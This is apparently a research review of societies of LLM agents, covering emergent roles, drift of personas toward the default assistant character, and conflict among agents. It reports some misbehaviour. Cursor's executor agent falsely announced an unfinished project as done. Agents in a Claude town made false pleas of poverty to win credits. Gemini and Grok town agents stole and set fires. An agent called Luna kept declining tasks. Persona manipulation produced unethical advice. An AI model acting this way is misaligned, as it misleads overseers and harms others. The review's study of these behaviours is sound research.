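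Sami first wrote news summaries, which got three views at most. On the sixth day someone told it to write about itself instead, and the resulting essay, "I Die Every 30 Minutes", got more than 200 views. Sami then wrote essays regularly, and in June a stranger paid $5 for a book of twenty of them. Nobody had assigned Sami the role of essayist, but one person's advice helped it become one, much like the miller's request in the invented village.

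The silhouette score for the agents' unprompted writing rose from near zero between early April and mid-May, while the score for their Discord messages stayed low. Masumori and colleagues calculated the scores for successive six-day periods, corrected for differences in the amount of text, and plotted them without giving exact values. Because the embeddings capture content, they don't interpret the rise as a sign of stable personality. An agent that writes about music is easy to distinguish from one that writes about its budget, even if both write in the same style.

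The average score also can't show whether agents on the same model diverged. If sami's texts were indistinguishable from uro's, and liv's from ne's, those four agents would score about zero, but the agents me and nyx could still raise the average. A separate score for sami and uro would show whether those two diverged. One mostly wrote and the other composed music, which suggests that they did.

Differences between the models could explain more of the rise than its near-zero starting point suggests. In El Kandoussi's group chats, different models behaved about as similarly as copies of one model when their system prompt was empty, with a similarity of 0.89. A two-line prompt with the agents' names was enough to bring out the differences. A change of prompt can therefore reveal differences between models that were hidden before, and Masumori and colleagues rewrote the OpenLife prompt in late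 April, in the middle of the rise. They removed the assistant wording and described the agents as artificial life. (Sami's post dates this change to its fifth day, so its own prompt may have changed earlier.)

The positions in the group come from a network of who mentioned or replied to whom on Discord. Sami was the hub, the agent others addressed most. Liv was the connector, the agent that addressed others most, and nyx was peripheral. Sami was also the first agent to arrive, and nyx was the only one running on a small local model, so seniority and the choice of model may partly explain their positions. The researchers don't report whether the positions changed from week to week.

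Masumori and colleagues also measured how much of the conversation the agents started themselves. They counted a Discord message as a reaction if someone had written in the previous 15 minutes, and otherwise as spontaneous. Almost all messages were reactions at first, but the spontaneous share rose steeply after the prompt changed, and eventually most messages were spontaneous. The researchers think the new prompt plausibly drove much of this increase, but say they can't separate its effect from emergence. Their definition may also have contributed, because a message in a quiet channel is more likely to count as spontaneous, and the channel became quieter after the allowance capped the agents' spending.

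An agent can also keep up a habit for months without showing any sign of a role in the group. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes an agent in the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents share a group chat. Luna repeatedly declined to join meetings, puzzles and internal studies. Whenever an automated message prompted it about idling, it gave nearly the same answer, that it was respecting the limits of its assigned goal. The goal, the model and Luna's earlier replies could all have sustained this habit.

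### Sixteen Claudes and a compiler

Coding teams have a shared product and a clear reason to divide the work. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, from early 2026, describes sixteen agents on Claude Opus 4.6 that wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. In two weeks, they produced 100,000 lines of code, and the compiler could compile the Linux kernel.

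The agents had little opportunity to develop individual histories. Each session began in a fresh container with no memory of earlier ones. Only the code and notes carried over, and every later session had access to them, so the team's memory was shared. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, or about 125 for each of the sixteen places on the team. If all sixteen ran continuously, the average session lasted less than three hours.

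Carlini used no manager agent. Each agent usually picked the next most obvious problem and claimed it by creating a small file, which kept two agents from taking the same task. This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. When the agents moved on to the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random. This test setup gave the agents different bugs to work on in the remaining files, so their work diverged again.

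Carlini assigned the lasting specialties. He put one agent in charge of merging duplicate code and another of making the compiler faster. Others worked on the efficiency of the compiled programs, worked on the documentation, or critiqued the design as an experienced programmer would. He doesn't describe any agent adopting such a specialty on its own.

Anthropic also introduced differences among nine agents doing alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. The agents worked in separate environments and shared their findings and code. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, all nine ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each received its own deliberately vague starting direction but otherwise decided for itself what to do. Any later specialization could therefore have come from the direction Anthropic assigned.

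### Equal rank at Cursor

Cursor began with the arrangement closest to a test of emergent roles. Lin recounts in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents had equal status and used a shared file to see what the others were doing and claim tasks. They often held on to the file for too long, so twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then let them read the file freely, which removed much of the waiting. But the agents still avoided difficult tasks in favor of small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a large piece of work.

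Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the role designs that followed. In one version, a planner wrote a plan, an executor carried it out with workers' help, and a judge decided whether to continue. This solved many coordination problems, but the team could move only as fast as its slowest worker. Cursor then merged planning into the executor's job. The overloaded executor stopped at random, did the workers' tasks itself and announced that the project was finished when it wasn't.

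The final version separated planners, which wrote no code, from workers, which only wrote code. Hundreds of agents ran at once for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. Lin thinks the similarity to human software teams may be emergent, since nobody had explicitly trained the models to work this way. But Cursor's engineers chose this structure after trying several others, so it is better evidence of what worked than of what the agents would have chosen.

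Cursor defined the planner's job, but the planners worked out their own specialties during the run. A planner could create subplanners and give each of them part of its area. A screenshot published by the programmer Simon Willison shows nine planners and 111 tasks in progress after almost 46 hours. One planner was responsible for how the browser matched style rules to parts of a page, and another for how it read style sheets.

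Lin attributes the agents' caution to the lack of hierarchy. He gives no counts of avoided tasks and no controlled comparison, so other explanations remain possible. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* mentions that agents had learned to leave core code alone when working on existing projects with people. If all twenty agents shared that habit, probably none would have volunteered for a major change. Carlini's agents also had no manager but completed a large project. They ran on a different model, and an extensive set of tests showed them what still needed fixing.

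Research on other teams partly supports Lin. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that self-organizing teams did worse than their best member, by up to 41.1% on machine-learning tasks, even when the agents knew who the expert was. The agents tended to average the expert's view with everyone else's instead of letting the expert lead, and larger teams did this more.

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) reports contrary evidence, at least for capable models. Her experiment covered 25,000 tasks, eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. Teams that worked in a fixed order but chose their own roles did 14% better than centrally coordinated teams. They also did 44% better than fully autonomous teams, so some imposed structure still helped. Weaker models did better with rigid structures.

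The chosen roles were probably short-lived. In Dochkina's experiment, eight agents came up with 5,006 different roles, or more than 600 each on average. An agent that changes its title this often is describing its current task. Many different roles would give the team high entropy, but its persistence score could be close to zero.

An assigned role doesn't guarantee specialization either. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) cites earlier findings that agents disobey their role descriptions and that role labels fail to produce the intended specialization. It describes a role prompt as a set of duties with nothing to make them binding. Cursor's final design relied on more than a prompt. Each worker had its own copy of the code, couldn't communicate with other workers, and sent its only report to the planner that had requested the task.

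By July 2026, Cursor had reduced its system to planners and workers and given it a new test, rebuilding the database program SQLite from its manual. Some teams ran on one model, while others used an expensive model for planning and a cheaper one for the rest. The Decoder reports that every configuration eventually passed all the tests, so planners and workers can do quite different jobs on the same weights. Mixing models mainly saved money. A team running entirely on Claude Opus 4.8 cost $5,153, compared with $1,339 when a cheaper model did the workers' jobs.

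Cursor also varied what agents in the same role could see. One reviewer received a worker's full transcript, another only the finished output, and a third only the codebase. None caught every mistake, but together they were more reliable. Similarly, Seymour Cash stopped a giveaway that Claudius had been talked into during a conversation Cash hadn't joined. Having different information may improve a second opinion more than having a different job title. But Cursor gave all its agents the same guide of useful discoveries at startup, which would tend to make their knowledge more alike.

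The same article mentions a larger team, in which 64 instances of an early version of Claude Fable 5 did most of the work of rewriting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language. They wrote more than a million lines in 11 days, but The Decoder doesn't describe how they divided the work.

### Individual habits on Moltbook

Moltbook has far more agents than any of these teams, and many have been active for months. But they run on several models and belong to different owners, so differences between them can't be attributed to experience alone. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. The platform is more useful for studying whether agents keep their habits.

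In the first weeks, agents mostly kept posting similar content. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared the earlier and later halves of each agent's posts, for agents with at least ten. The average content usually changed only modestly, and agents were as likely to move away from the platform's average as toward it. They didn't start writing more like their own popular posts or like posts they had commented on. The most influential agents changed from day to day, so no fixed group of leaders emerged. The most active agents seemed the most stable, but this may be partly because an average of many posts varies less than an average of few.

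In a longer study, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) followed 30,076 agents for nearly five months and found that the agents gradually repeated themselves more. The researchers measured how much an agent's posts and comments within one week differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means identical and two unrelated Reddit posts average about 0.89. Agents averaged 0.49 and Reddit users 0.79. Over an agent's first four weeks, its score fell by 0.013 a week, or roughly 8% in total.

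The agents became only slightly more like each other. The distance between an agent's posts and the most similar posts by other agents averaged 0.32 and fell by 0.0024 a week, or about 2% over the same period. Fewer than half of the agents tracked for at least four weeks moved closer to the others. Agents' ranks on these measures were fairly stable, with a week-to-week correlation of about 0.7. About one agent in eight ranked in the top fifth for both variety and distinctness. So an agent can become more repetitive and remain recognizably different from the rest.

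Some of that distinctness came from owners continuing to adjust their agents. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners of relatively distinctive agents. Fifty had changed their agent's setup, and about two thirds did so at least weekly. In an interview, one owner said he had broadened his agent's subject from affordable food to finance after its replies became repetitive. Another saw his agent give identical replies to different posts, which he called "a complete loss of individuality".

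The agents' self-descriptions are a poor guide to their habits. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 62% of agents described themselves in terms of AI or technology, and that 97.9% never posted in a community matching the topic of their profile. It also reports that profiles and posts shared only 2.3% of their vocabulary, but this figure is less informative. If a profile has 20 different words and the agent's posts have 1,000, the overlap can't exceed 2% even if every word in the profile appears in the posts.

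Lasting relationships were apparently rare too. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that autonomous agents returned each other's comments at a rate 23 times lower than people do on social networks. It also traced most of the platform's dramatic content, including new religions and manifestos against humans, to agents that showed strong signs of direct human prompting. But in the fifty-agent world of Alisch and colleagues, agents usually answered each other's private messages, so the lack of reciprocity on Moltbook may come more from the platform's public feed and size than from the agents.

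## How far agents fall back to the model's default character

Experiments find a lot of drift in agents' personas, but only some of it leads to the assistant character, the helpful, polite manner a model shows without a persona. A common claim is that agents lose their differences over time and return to this character. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) sums up earlier research as showing that personas "reliably decay" toward an average identity as the context, the text a model receives, gets longer. The agents on Moltbook fit the common claim poorly, because they stayed almost as different from one another as before, even though they repeated themselves more as the weeks passed.

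People use "reversion" to describe three patterns. An agent can stop behaving as its persona description says. Isabella in Smallville came close to this when she took up other residents' interest in literature, and so did the prison guards that began writing the prisoner's lines. Agents can also start to write alike while still doing different jobs, as Cash and Claudius did in Anthropic's shop. Finally, agents can converge on unusual behavior that matches neither their personas nor the ordinary assistant, as when the shop agents talked overnight about eternal transcendence. A measure of similarity between the agents' messages would rise in all three cases.

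### Why personas fade

The most obvious cause is training for helpfulness, which rewards much the same manner whatever the topic. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) calls it "persona collapse" when a group of agents with different personas varies less than the people they represent. It describes helpfulness training as a plausible but unproven contributor, and it found that training aimed specifically at personas didn't undo the collapse. Longer biographies may not help either, since *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that adding attributes to personas moved the model's internal representations of them closer together. Agents can be this similar from the first message, so their similarity isn't evidence that they drift.

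A persona can also lose influence during a conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own instruction, such as always replying in French or always sounding joyful. To test a copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a test question, and a program scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the French instruction, the score was the estimated probability that the answer was in French.

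Over 200 conversations with random pairs of instructions, the copies followed their own instruction less and less. They also began to follow their partner's instruction, which they could only pick up from its messages. So these agents lost their personas without necessarily returning to the default character.

Li and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention decay. To produce a token, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The persona's share is the sum of the weights on its tokens. If all tokens had equal weight, a persona of 100 tokens would have a share of 10% in a context of 1,000 tokens and 2.5% in one of 4,000. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the share instead stayed roughly level while an agent was writing and fell sharply between its turns, when the partner's text arrived. This shows only that attention and adherence to the persona fell together.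 But when the researchers artificially increased attention to the instruction, the model followed it better than it did with two other remedies at the same loss of performance.

This experiment used old models and put the persona at the start of a conversation that kept growing. Harnesses like Smallville's repeat the persona at every step, so it remains a large part of the prompt. Attention decay should therefore matter less there than in a long chat.

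Imitation is another cause, because each agent's message becomes part of the other's prompt. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) describes pairs of models that talked for 25 turns. Most conversations were coherent at first, but then each model began repeating the other's last message, and this usually continued to the end. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, compared debates between seven models on 20 controversial topics. Two copies of one model settled into a pattern typical of that model, whatever the topic. In mixed pairs, some models had more influence than others. Claude Haiku drew other models toward its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. Two copies start with the same habits, so imitation probably strengthens those habits unless the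 agents' prompts lead them to behave differently.

### Finding the assistant inside the model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character in the internal activity of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Inside a model, each token corresponds to long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers had the models play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under five different prompts, for 1,200 answers. Another model removed the answers that didn't express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations for the rest. They did the same for the models' answers without a persona. The assistant axis is the difference between two averages:

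axis = average for the default assistant − average for the role-played characters

Subtracting one average from another always gives some direction, so this alone doesn't prove much. A second analysis provides better evidence. It used only the characters and looked for the direction along which they differed most. In all three models, that direction was close to the assistant axis, with a similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer, where 1 means identical. Evaluators and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and hermits were at the other. The characters' positions also correlated at more than 0.92 between any two models.

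Moving a model's activations along the axis also changes its behaviour. When Qwen was prompted to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When Lu and colleagues pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When pushed further, the models often became mystical or theatrical. Professional personas such as lawyer or researcher are close to the assistant, and the unmodified models usually adopted them while still identifying as an AI. If this also holds for newer models, many job titles in working teams change an agent's default character very little.

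### Which conversations move a model

To see how a model moves along the axis, Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics. They gave the model no persona and had another model play the user. The model stayed near the assistant end when asked for help with code or writing. It drifted away in therapy-style conversations about emotional problems and when users pressed it about its own nature and awareness. This drift is the opposite of reversion, and it shows that a conversation's topic can matter more than its length.

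The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. They didn't study groups, but agents in a shared chat receive mostly the same messages, which might move them to similar positions at the same time.

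Ordinary tasks can also return a model to its default character. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker who helped with insider trading, and it consistently gave unethical advice. The user then asked for practical explanations, such as how a hobby trader should research investments, and the model's activations returned to the assistant's usual range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, the model refused in half of the reruns. This is only one conversation, but it suggests that an agent with a colourful persona and a long list of office tasks could lose much of that persona just by doing the tasks.

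The researchers also found a way to hold a model near the assistant end, which they call activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the position on the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 2 and the position is 5, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is −1, the minimum is −3, so the formula moves the activation 3 units up the axis, to position 2.

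Applying capping to some of the layers in Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers to persona-based manipulation by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. In a simulated conversation where a user came to believe they were discovering a theory of AI sentience, the uncapped Qwen encouraged the belief, while the capped version answered cautiously.

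Capping might also make agents on one model more alike, since it moves a bard's activations toward a consultant's, but Lu and colleagues didn't measure this. The capped Qwen would still play the information broker, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. None of the three models was among the most capable available, and none reasoned before answering, so current agents may behave differently.

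### Spiritual bliss and its successors

The system card for Claude 4, a report Anthropic published with the models in May 2025, describes the best-known case of copies converging. Anthropic connected two instances of Claude Opus 4 and gave them an open-ended prompt, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the instances soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or messages that represented silence. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and says it didn't train the model to behave this way.

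In 200 such conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, an average of 96 times, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. An Anthropic researcher said in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that the conversations differed in flavour and exact endpoint, but basically all followed the same course.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the pattern to an AI image generator repeatedly copying its own output. A slight bias can become extreme if every copy adds to it. If each message were 5% more effusive than the one before, effusiveness would grow by a factor of about 1.4 after seven messages (1.05⁷) and 4.3 after thirty (1.05³⁰). This fits Anthropic's observation that when the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically after some philosophy and gratitude but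 before the spiritual stage. The full pattern therefore depended partly on a setup that kept them talking.

Giving the model a task made the pattern less common but didn't always prevent it. In automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role, about 13% of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. One interaction began with Claude planning a criminal network on the darknet and ended with lines about a gateless gate. The partner in these tests was an auditor trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the state doesn't require two copies with the same open-ended prompt.

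Newer Claude models still converge, but no longer on spiritual bliss. For the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic repeated the experiment with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model and did not find spiritual bliss in any model from the 4.5 generation onward.

| Model | How many of its conversations ended | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
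| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to end | 55% |

The topics changed too. Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on its uncertainty about its own experience. Some pairs first invented a small task but abandoned it within a few turns.

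So the shared state depends on the model and can change from one version to the next. The copies in each pair had almost nothing to distinguish them, with no personas, separate histories or work, so the experiment shows what copies do when the prompt supplies no differences. The results don't show that agents with different jobs would reach the same state, and they don't cover Claude models released after April 2026.

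### What lasts in longer runs

Few experiments directly track whether agents built on one model keep their personas over a long run. Ng and colleagues did in *MicroVerse*, using personas that ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. They expected ruthless agents to add rules that protect others more often than helpful agents would add harmful ones if training pulls agents toward the model's default assistant character.

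In three runs of 40 steps, only eight of the 75 agent histories included a change to the agent's self-description. The ruthless group gained two protective rules in each of the two runs with more frequent reflection and none in the third. The deeply helpful group had no net change in such rules. One would expect this difference if agents were pulled toward the assistant, but the numbers are tiny. Ng and colleagues add that the desert setting or the side-by-side descriptions in the prompt could have encouraged moral language. Most of the ruthless agents left their descriptions as they were, though their behaviour may still have changed.

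Some personas are easier to recognize than others. *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (2026) ran a nine-turn discussion between five personas based on Moltbook posts and matched each message to a persona by its content. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The method correctly matched eight of the nine messages from a risk-loving trader, but on average it rated an existentialist's messages as more likely to come from another persona. This doesn't show that the existentialist lost its character over time, because its language may have been too common among the other personas.

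Of the differences between agents, style in shared conversation seems to be the least durable. Takata and colleagues' blank agents and the OpenLife agents both differed less in their messages to each other than in what they wrote for themselves. A shared channel puts the same recent text into every agent's prompt, which makes similar replies more likely, while an agent's own memory supplies text that the others don't have.

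The memory transplants in the fifty-agent world are the strongest evidence that memory can keep agents different from one another. Replacing an agent's memory moved its test results more than halfway toward the donor's. It would have had little effect if agents always fell back to the default character. Cloos and colleagues' island agents also kept different skills and habits despite having the same persona.

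Liu argues that saving reflections as text isn't enough to make agents distinct, and that reflection has to change a stored disposition, a table of probabilities for moving between states such as calm and impulsive. In his simulation, agents became distinct when their reflections changed this table, but not when the reflections were only saved. However, the simulation had no language model to read the saved reflections and act on them, as the model on the island did with the agents' notes.

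On this evidence, differences in skills, contacts and current work can last, because notes, follow lists and separate tasks bring them back into the prompt. Tone and mood fade more easily, especially when agents mostly read each other's messages. A written persona falls in between, and lasts better when the harness keeps it prominent and the work doesn't constantly call for an ordinary assistant.

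Memory can also keep agents similar. If a harness stores a night of ecstatic messages in two agents' memories, both may continue in that style the next morning.

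## How much conflict arose, and what explains it

Agents built on one model seldom harmed each other in the eight cases, and no case is known to have produced groups that stayed opposed. The main exceptions are the Gemini and Grok towns in *Emergence World*, where all ten residents in each ran on the same model and still stole, punched and set fires. Serious harm seems to have required both a simulation that allowed it and a model whose agents tended to cause it, and most of the simulations didn't allow it.

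### From disagreement to harm

Agents are in conflict when they pursue incompatible aims to one another's detriment. The mildest form is a difference of opinion, which often does no damage. In a rivalry for a resource, whatever one agent gets is lost to another. Harm means that an agent makes another worse off on purpose, for example by stealing from it. The most serious form is a lasting division into opposed groups. Failures of coordination don't belong on this scale because the agents share an aim, as when Cash and Claudius both tried to buy the same item for their shop.

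| Case | Most serious form reported | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Smallville | Difference of opinion about a candidate for mayor | The agents' conversations |
| Agents with no personality | None on the grid; rivalry for space in the later bar | A limit on comfortable attendance |
| Project Sid | Difference of opinion about taxes | The influencers' prompts |
| Fifty-agent world | None reported; most contacts lapsed | – |
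| Claude town | Rivalry for credits, with false pleas of poverty | The agents' choices |
| Gemini and Grok towns | Harm, including theft and arson | The agents' choices, encouraged by some prompts |
| GPT-5-mini town | Harm, but only two crimes | The agents' choices |
| Guards and prisoners | Hostile language over yard time and escape | Assigned roles and goals |
| Project Vend | Difference of opinion about discounts | A manager told to stress profit |
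| OpenLife and coding teams | Rivalry for access to a shared file at Cursor | The design of the software |

Some of these placements are debatable. An agent that gets a credit by falsely claiming to be poor takes it from an agent that may need it, so this could also count as harm. Most of the entries also come from one run or a few, so the table shows what can happen but not how often.

Groups did form, but without visible opposition between them. Alisch and colleagues report that contacts in the fifty-agent world formed clusters about as distinct as those in human social networks. *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (2024) examined an online society of 33,299 chatbots and found communities based on a common language and, among the English-speaking bots, on similar content. Agents grouped by writing about the same things have no particular reason to oppose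 other groups.

### Training to agree

One explanation for the general calm is that developers train models to be agreeable. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models trained this way seek consensus even without persona prompts. Smallville's polite residents and the Claude town's near-unanimous votes fit this explanation well.

The best-known experiment on the question is by Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*. They gave ten agents on gpt-3.5-turbo different personas and different opinions about a claim known to be true or false, such as that global warming is a government conspiracy. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another read it and gave its own opinion. A second model rated that opinion from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

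The agents' opinions started with a standard deviation of 1.49 and moved much closer together without further instructions. Chuang and colleagues then added confirmation bias to the prompts. In the strong version, they told agents to believe only information that supported their views and dismiss everything else. The table gives the average spread of opinions at the end, across 15 topics.

| Confirmation bias in the prompt | False claims | True claims |
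|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Weak | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Strong | 1.24 | 1.52 |

Agents therefore agreed by default, but a short instruction could largely remove this tendency. The agreement also didn't come entirely from agreeableness, since agents that never interacted and only gave their opinion ten times drifted toward the truth as well. They all drew on the same knowledge in the model's weights. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) provides more recent evidence of such a drift. In some model families, a group's support for the correct answer moved outside the range of its members' starting opinions, which couldn't happen if the agents only averaged one another's views.

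The wording of a claim affected whether the agents corrected a false belief. When all ten began by strongly supporting the claim that global warming is a hoax, they ended up rejecting it, with an average of −1.3. When they all began with much the same false belief, but worded as strong rejection of the claim that warming is real, the average moved only from −2 to −1.2, so they still rejected the true claim.

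Copies also tend to agree when there is no truth to find. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, a study that appeared in the journal *Science Advances* in 2026, assigned each agent one of two meaningless options at random. One agent at a time then saw everyone else's current choice and chose again. No prompt told the agents to agree. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first option followed one formula:

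P = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model follows the majority. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Suppose 30 of 50 agents favour the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent picks that option with a probability of 0.55. If β is 3.75, a value that fits GPT-4 Turbo, the probability is about 0.82. At this higher value, the majority usually grows, which makes later agents even more likely to join it.

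The majority force tended to weaken as groups grew. Llama 3 70B agents could reliably agree in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o agents up to about 80, and GPT-4 Turbo agents up to about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested. These models are all old now, but the more capable ones among them could generally agree in larger groups.

Researchers started with a group of 150 Llama agents and split any group that hadn't agreed within the allotted time, until the groups were small enough to agree. No agent chose to leave, so the splits don't show that factions formed. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, points out that the agents also had no memory, no reward and nothing at stake.

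Following the majority is a poor way to catch mistakes. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with nine models and a hundred pairs of opposing opinions. Each agent's choice depended on the majority and on the model's bias toward one position. Conformity could hold a group in a harmful position even though its members behaved well individually.

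A group of agents can choose the opposite of what its members prefer individually. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied populations that converge on one of two words. According to City St George's, University of London, where two of the researchers work, individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more moved toward "gay", so testing only single agents or groups of five would not have revealed the reversal.

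Agents that never object also fail to correct each other. Cash, the manager of Anthropic's shop, approved most requests for leniency. This avoided conflict, but Cash was supposed to refuse the bad requests.

Training to agree explains much of the politeness and consensus, but it can't explain why the Gemini and Grok towns were violent, since those models are commercial assistants too. No one has run the same society on a model before and after this training. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that they used only models trained on human feedback, so they couldn't separate the effect of that training from the effect of shared knowledge.

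### A common goal in the prompt

Agents may also get along because their prompts give them the same goal. Altera's thirty villagers shared a community goal, and coding agents work on one product, so they gain little by obstructing each other. But agents can evidently get along without a common goal. The agents in the fifty-agent world had no goal, and buyers and sellers in Anthropic's marketplace reached deals despite their opposed interests.

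In a stricter test, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) told each agent to maximize its own income over many months. It used GovSim, a simulation of shared natural resources. Five agents running on the same model catch fish from a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then learn what everyone caught and can discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons.

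If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake fills up again, so the group can continue indefinitely. If each takes two tons more, the group catches 60 tons and leaves 40, which double to 80. The same catch the next month leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month, those 40 tons are less than the group's usual catch, and the agents empty the lake.

GovSim has two other versions with the same arithmetic, one in which shepherds share a pasture and one in which factory owners pollute a river. Piatti and colleagues ran each version five times per model. The table shows how often the resource lasted all twelve months.

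| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen 110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| All others | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Many of the weaker models used up the entire resource in the first month. This was a failure to cooperate, but there is little sign of hostility in it. When Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo classify what the agents said, 54% of the utterances were negotiation, 45% were information, and only 1% were excuses or punishment. (Those figures come from the models that lasted longer, so they say little about groups that collapsed before they had much chance to talk.)

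Ignorance explains many of the collapses better than greed does. When Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to the agents' memories stating how much each agent could take before the stock would shrink, survival increased by four months on average. In the fishery, Llama 3 70B went from surviving none of its five runs to surviving all of them. The researchers describe this as a form of moral reasoning, in which agents ask what would happen if everybody acted the same way. But the sentence also gave the agents the safe limit, so it may have helped mainly because they no longer had to calculate it.

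Discussion also helped, as agents built on the four most successful models overused the resource by 22% more without it. When a fifth agent, told to ignore the others' welfare, joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, overall survival dropped from 53% to 33%. In one successful run, the original four persuaded the newcomer to catch less. The goals in the prompt therefore matter, although five agents with separate goals could still manage a lake peacefully if they understood it.

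### Scarcity and the means of harm

Most of the peaceful worlds gave agents little to fight over and no way to hurt anyone. Smallville's residents couldn't starve, and the agents in the fifty-agent world could only communicate. The violence occurred in *Emergence World*, which combined scarcity with tools for harming others. But the agents in the Claude town had the same needs and tools and committed no crimes, which suggests that scarcity and tools alone don't explain the violence.

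*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested scarcity more directly with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. It used GovSim's fishery, but every agent needed seven units of fish per round, and an agent that couldn't cover a shortfall from its savings was permanently removed. In half the conditions, agents could also write laws as short programs, which took effect if a majority approved.

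| Lake's capacity | Safe total catch at the end | Needed by five agents | Nobody starved, without laws | Nobody starved, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

In the abundant lake without laws, at least one agent lasted all twelve rounds in 72.5% of runs. Most of the 2024 models did worse, though the added need for food makes the two experiments hard to compare. The benefit of laws in that lake was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

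The smallest lake could feed four agents but not five. Agents often proposed laws that removed a member, and these laws could name the member. Across all three lakes, 16.9% of proposals were removals with a preview that showed voters who would be removed, and only 1.6% of those passed. Rejecting removals did not protect the members. In the smallest lake, an average of 0.45 of the five agents were left at the end.

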